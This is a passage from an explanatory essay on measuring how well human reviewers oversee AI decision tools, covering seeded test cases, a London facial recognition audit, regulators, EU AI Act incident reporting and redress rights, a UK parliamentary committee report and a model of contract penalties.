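Office A has good software and attentive officials. Office B has poor software and officials who miss 95% of its errors. As before, *e* is the share of flags that are wrong; *h* is the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and *f* is the share of correct flags that they overturn. The override rate is *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*. A manager who knows only this rate cannot work out *e*, *h* or *f*.

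A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it may come from bad software or from officials who distrust good software. Setting a minimum rate would lead to worse decisions. If head office required officials to override 5% of flags to show they were paying attention, Office A would have to reverse 50 flags, at least 30 of which were correct.

Changes in the override rate are more informative than the rate itself. If overrides fall from 8% to 2% in the month after managers introduce a speed target, and neither the software nor the mix of claims has changed, the target is the likely cause. Managers still need another method to find out how many errors officials now miss.

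### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case, with a known right answer, that the agency places in a reviewer's normal work. Researchers use known answers in the same way. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of knee scans in which automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance. The researchers could calculate this because they knew which knees were injured.

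Airports have used seeded cases for many years. Software for "threat image projection" adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. Within seconds, the software shows her that she found or missed a test image. The airport can also count how many test images each screener finds.

A benefits office could do something similar with fraud flags:

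1. An expert from outside the review team collects past flags that proved wrong, with evidence such as payslips. She adds some correct flags, because an official who overrode everything would otherwise get full marks.
2. She changes names and other identifying details, and a second expert confirms that each case still has one right answer.
3. The office adds a few of these cases to the queue each week, at random and in the same format as real ones.
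4. A block in the payment system prevents any decision on them from taking effect.
5. The office records the decision, the reasons and the time taken.
6. The official soon learns that the case was a test, and what the right answer was.
7. The office sorts the missed errors by type and looks for the cause, such as a confusing screen or too little time.

#### How many cases an office needs

Suppose the office wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its officials miss fewer than 5% of errors. If they missed exactly 5%, they would catch any one seeded error with probability 0.95, and all of *n* errors with probability 0.95ⁿ. The office needs that last probability to be below 5%. It is 5.1% with 58 errors and 4.85% with 59, so the smallest test that works uses 59 seeded errors, and the officials must catch all of them.

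The test is demanding even for good reviewers. A team that misses only 1% of errors has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. The office can make the test fairer by using more cases and allowing a miss or two, as long as it sets both numbers in advance.

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance that a team missing 1% of errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
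| 2 | 124 | 87% |

In an office with 1,200 flags a week, 12 seeded cases would add 1% to the workload. If half of them contained an error, the office would reach 59 errors in about ten weeks, which would be enough to judge the team. But one careless official may go unnoticed in a team result. If three of the four officials missed nothing and the fourth missed 20%, the team's average would be 5%. Testing each official separately to the same standard would take about nine months.

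An office needs far fewer cases to discover that its review is weak. Officials who catch 60% of errors would miss about 24 of the 59, and the problem would be obvious after the first dozen cases.

The calculation is valid only if the seeded errors resemble the real ones. If all 59 involve seasonal income, a perfect score does not measure how well the officials notice when the software has mixed up two people's tax records.

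#### Objections to seeded cases

Reviewers will know that the office tests them, just as airport screeners know they are tested. That is acceptable if they cannot tell which cases are tests, and an employer should not test staff secretly. A bigger problem is that the extra errors in test cases can make reviewers more alert than usual. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for an object missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A month of intensive testing would therefore overstate how well reviewers usually catch errors. Adding a few test cases each week, all year, will give the office a more realistic result.

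Seeded cases may also be easier to catch than real errors, because the expert can only copy errors that somebody has already discovered, and unnoticed errors are probably harder to catch. An official may also try to check a made-up claimant's income by phone, and someone needs to answer. The office could have a colleague play the claimant, or stop the test when the official asks to call and count the request as a success. The second option takes less work but does not test how the official would interpret the answer.

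Airport experience supports this concern. In 2015, according to press reports, undercover US government testers got mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These testers went through the whole checkpoint, including the body scanner and any hand search, whereas projected images test only whether a screener notices something on a screen. An agency should occasionally test its whole process too, from the first flag to the payment.

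The most serious risk is that a test case leaks into real decisions. A false flag on a real person's file could stop her rent money or stay in a database that another agency consults. An office that handles claims can reduce this risk by using invented claimants and blocking payments on test cases. An ambulance control room should run tests in a copy of its system, because even a brief false emergency could delay help for a real patient. Police can run tests with volunteers who agree to have their faces on a watchlist.

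Managers can also spoil the test by punishing individual misses. Officials would then have good reason to override every doubtful flag and to warn each other about test cases they recognise. The results are most useful when managers treat them first as evidence about workload, training and software.

#### Should the law require such tests?

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the AI Act was adopted, argued that the Act wrongly assumed oversight would work if the system was designed for it. It proposed randomised trials of human oversight as part of each high-risk system's conformity assessment. Such a trial could assign some cases to reviewers who see the AI's advice and others to reviewers who don't, then compare their decisions. If the system showed biases that reviewers could not prevent, nobody would be allowed to use it in that form.

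The final Act requires providers to test their systems but does not require trials of this kind. The proposal is sound, since a law that relies on reviewers to reduce risk should require evidence that reviewers reduce it. But a conformity assessment takes place before an office starts using the product, so a trial with the provider's well-rested volunteers could not show how four officials with 1,200 flags a week will perform. Lawmakers would get better evidence by also requiring deployers to run seeded cases and publish the results. Small deployers, which may see only a few dozen outputs a year, could share a set of test cases or use a trial from a similar office.

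### An audit of London's facial recognition trials

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex carried out one of the few audits that examined reviewers at work as well as the software. Between June 2018 and February 2019 they observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition, which scanned real crowds and led to arrests. They sat in the control room, joined officers on the street, attended briefings, interviewed those involved and read the force's documents. They also followed each alert to its outcome.

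| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts they could analyse | 42 |
| Rejected by officers as not credible | 16 |
| Accepted as credible | 26 |
| Accepted, but the person disappeared into the crowd | 4 |
| Person stopped, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Person stopped, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 matches, but identity checks confirmed only eight, hence Green's figure that police overestimated the matches' accuracy threefold. Assuming all 16 rejected matches were wrong, and excluding the four people who disappeared, officers caught 16 of 30 false matches, or 53%. Their review spared up to 16 people a needless stop, but they still accepted almost half the false matches. Fussey and Murray also found a presumption in favour of stopping people the system had flagged.

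The sample is small, and nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whom officers did not stop. The researchers also could not count wanted people who walked past without an alert. Later software is more accurate, so the 53% is weak evidence of how well London's officers do today.

A later test dealt with some of these problems by using known faces. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had about 400 volunteers walk past police cameras during real deployments, with their photographs on a watchlist. At the recommended setting the software recognised about 89% of them. Differences in false alerts between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that setting, but more sensitive settings produced significantly more false alerts for black people. The laboratory did not test the officers who judged the alerts. A police force could combine the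 two methods by adding some volunteers who only resemble people on the list and counting how many false matches its officers reject.

### Who checks from outside

An agency that marks its own work has reasons to choose easy tests, so people also need checks by bodies it does not control.

Data protection authorities can demand records, inspect an organisation and impose fines, as the Dutch authority did with Uber. Britain's authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also publishes audit criteria. The ICO's *Human review* calls for reviewers with appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. An auditor can check whether reviewers have authority by asking for examples of overrides and finding out what happened to the reviewers who made them.

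Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, and so without the safeguards the law requires. The ICO did not test individual decisions, so it could not say how many applicants lost out. The finding is worrying because an employer that wrongly believes a person is making the decisions has no reason to check how well that person makes them.

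Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can ask for documents and logs, test a product and order its withdrawal. They are best placed to find a fault in software that hundreds of offices use, while a data protection authority is more likely to investigate one claimant's case.

Courts can force an agency to disclose evidence and can declare a whole scheme unlawful, as the Hague court did with SyRI. But they must wait for someone to bring a case, and they see only the evidence the parties provide.

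Journalists and campaign groups often find systems that nobody has announced. In 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, set up a register of automated tools used by public authorities. The charity's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* counted 55 tools and explains that the list was compiled from investigations by reporters, charities and academics. Journalists and campaign groups cannot compel an agency to answer, so their findings depend on leaks, information requests and persistence.

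Official bodies have legal powers but may lack the money to use them. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports evidence that British regulators gave in February 2026. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35% cut. Regulators said much of their enforcement came after the harm. The commission, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom cannot require approval before an AI product goes on sale.

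### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. An incident counts as serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
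- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first, then the authorities.

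The word "indirectly" means that the provider cannot avoid the duty just because a person made the final decision, such as when an official approves a false flag and a claimant unlawfully loses her benefit. But somebody has to notice the incident first. This is harder with wrongful suspensions than with a car crash, because even a thousand of them may look like ordinary decisions until someone compares them.

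The duty also leaves out near misses, such as a wrong drug dose that a nurse corrects in time. Reporting them would be valuable because the next nurse may not notice the error. Britain has no general duty to report incidents or near misses. In 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this gap among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also mentioned poor protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that an office's reviewers approve everything.

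### What an affected person can do

Article 86 of the AI Act will let a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right has several conditions:

- The deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
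- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right, and no law makes an exception.

A claimant whose benefit stopped after a fraud flag could ask what the software had flagged, how much weight the official gave the flag and which facts decided the case. "An official considered all relevant information" would not be a meaningful answer.

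Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, a human review or compensation. To seek these, she must appeal under national law or rely on the GDPR, which lets people complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim damages. Article 85 of the AI Act also lets her complain to the market surveillance authority, but that authority's job is to deal with the system, not to restore her payment. Because lawmakers have postponed the rules on high-risk systems, Article 86 will probably have little practical use before December 2027.

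Compensation is harder to get. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. EU countries must apply a new directive on defective products by 9 December 2026. Bauer notes that it helps victims by requiring companies to disclose evidence and by letting courts presume a defect when proof is excessively difficult. But the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a pedestrian hit by a faulty car but not a claimant who has lost only money.

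Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act gives people the right to contest solely automated decisions and obtain human review. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Local councils must also explain the logic of these decisions clearly, according to *Humans in the Lead*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI). All these rights depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision, and usually only the organisation knows that. If employers are as confused about this as the ICO found, their applicants have little chance of knowing which rights they have.

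### What the UK's Joint Committee proposed

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. After more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, the committee concluded that British law was patchy and put too much responsibility on deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm than the companies that build the systems.

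The committee called for an AI Act that would ban the most dangerous uses and require approval before anyone could supply or use a system that posed a high risk to human rights. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, it also wanted a single AI regulator that could test systems, withdraw them from the market and order remedies for individuals without prohibitive costs, which would help people who cannot afford to go to court.

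Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee said a "human in the loop" should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the output properly. The committee asked ministers to put this in regulations and to ensure that people get enough information to challenge a decision effectively.

Ministers could do this without a new Act. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* explains that they already have the power to define "meaningful human involvement" in regulations, which Parliament must approve. The committee's definition would be an improvement, but an organisation could claim to meet it by writing a policy that calls its reviewers informed and independent. Regulations that also required test results would be harder to satisfy with a written policy alone.

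The proposal for a single regulator has drawn more opposition. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, argue that one body may not know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They also report concerns that new rules would burden small companies and push developers abroad. The regulators who gave evidence preferred a body to coordinate their work, and the ICO told the committee that it did not consider the privacy challenges "insurmountable under the current legislation". These objections to replacing specialist regulators are reasonable, but they are weaker against a central body that tests systems and passes on its findings, since 13 or more regulators are unlikely to all hire their own engineers.

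The government first responded in general terms. A spokesperson said that AI brought both opportunities and risks, and that Britain had the world's best-resourced AI security institute, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, and the committee wanted to give it legal powers. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* quotes the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, as warning that a "wait and see" approach means noticing growing risks too late.

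The government had until 14 November to reply formally. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments".

### A model of penalties and oversight

Bauer's paper examines whether penalty clauses in contracts for AI-assisted expert work could show business clients which providers have capable human overseers. The penalties are agreed in the contract, not imposed by regulators. A client can see a training certificate but not whether the provider's staff would catch a serious error. A provider with good staff can afford to promise a large payment if the work fails, while one without them would risk ruin. Clients can therefore use the promise to tell the two apart, much as a long guarantee can help a buyer tell a reliable car from a poor one.

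In the model, the payment must meet three conditions:

- It is large enough to compensate the client on average, although the client cannot prove every failure.
- The provider has enough money or insurance to pay it.
- A court would enforce it.

If a client can prove only 60% of failures, the payment must be at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, times the loss. The general formula for the smallest multiple that works is

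*m* = 1 / [*θ*(1 − *ξκ*)]

Here *θ* is the basic chance of proving a failure, *ξ* is how far the checking tool relies on the same AI model as the tool that produced the work, and *κ* is the share of errors the two tools have in common. If *θ* is 0.8 and *ξκ* is 0.25, the multiple is 1.67. If the checking tool is fully independent, *ξ* is zero and the multiple falls to 1.25.

The difficulty is the third condition. Since 2015 English courts have enforced such a clause unless the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court will enforce a high payment if it accepts the upkeep of human oversight as such an interest, and otherwise only ordinary compensation. But clients will pay for oversight only if the promises are believable, which depends on what they expect courts to enforce. If they expect a multiple of *m*, courts end up enforcing

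*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λF*(*m*)

where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which *m* is high enough and *λ* is the most that courts would add to ordinary compensation. The law settles where *D*(*m*) equals *m*.

Ordinary compensation, with *m* = 1, is always a stable point, because no promise works there and courts see nothing extra to protect. If *λ* is above about 1.95, there is a second stable point at a higher multiple. Between the two is a threshold, which Bauer puts at 1.77 for England. Expectations above the threshold rise towards the higher multiple, and those below it fall to ordinary compensation. A brief withdrawal of cover by insurers has no lasting effect, but if it lasts long enough to push expectations below the threshold, restoring the cover does not bring back the higher multiple.

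In practice, penalties may fail to support oversight even when everyone would benefit from them. But the figures come from legal sources and assumed cases, not from data on real contracts. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest in this sense. A computer check confirmed the logic of part of the proof, but not the assumptions. In the paper, Bauer discloses running a compliance consultancy.

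The model assumes that neither clients nor regulators can observe whether overseers are capable. Seeded cases weaken that assumption. A benefits office that hires a contractor to review flags could require the contractor to pay whenever it misses more than an agreed number of seeded errors. Because the office would know the right answers in advance, it could prove each failure, and by the model's formula ordinary compensation might then be enough. However, the money would go to the office, because the claimant whose benefits stopped has no contract with the reviewer.
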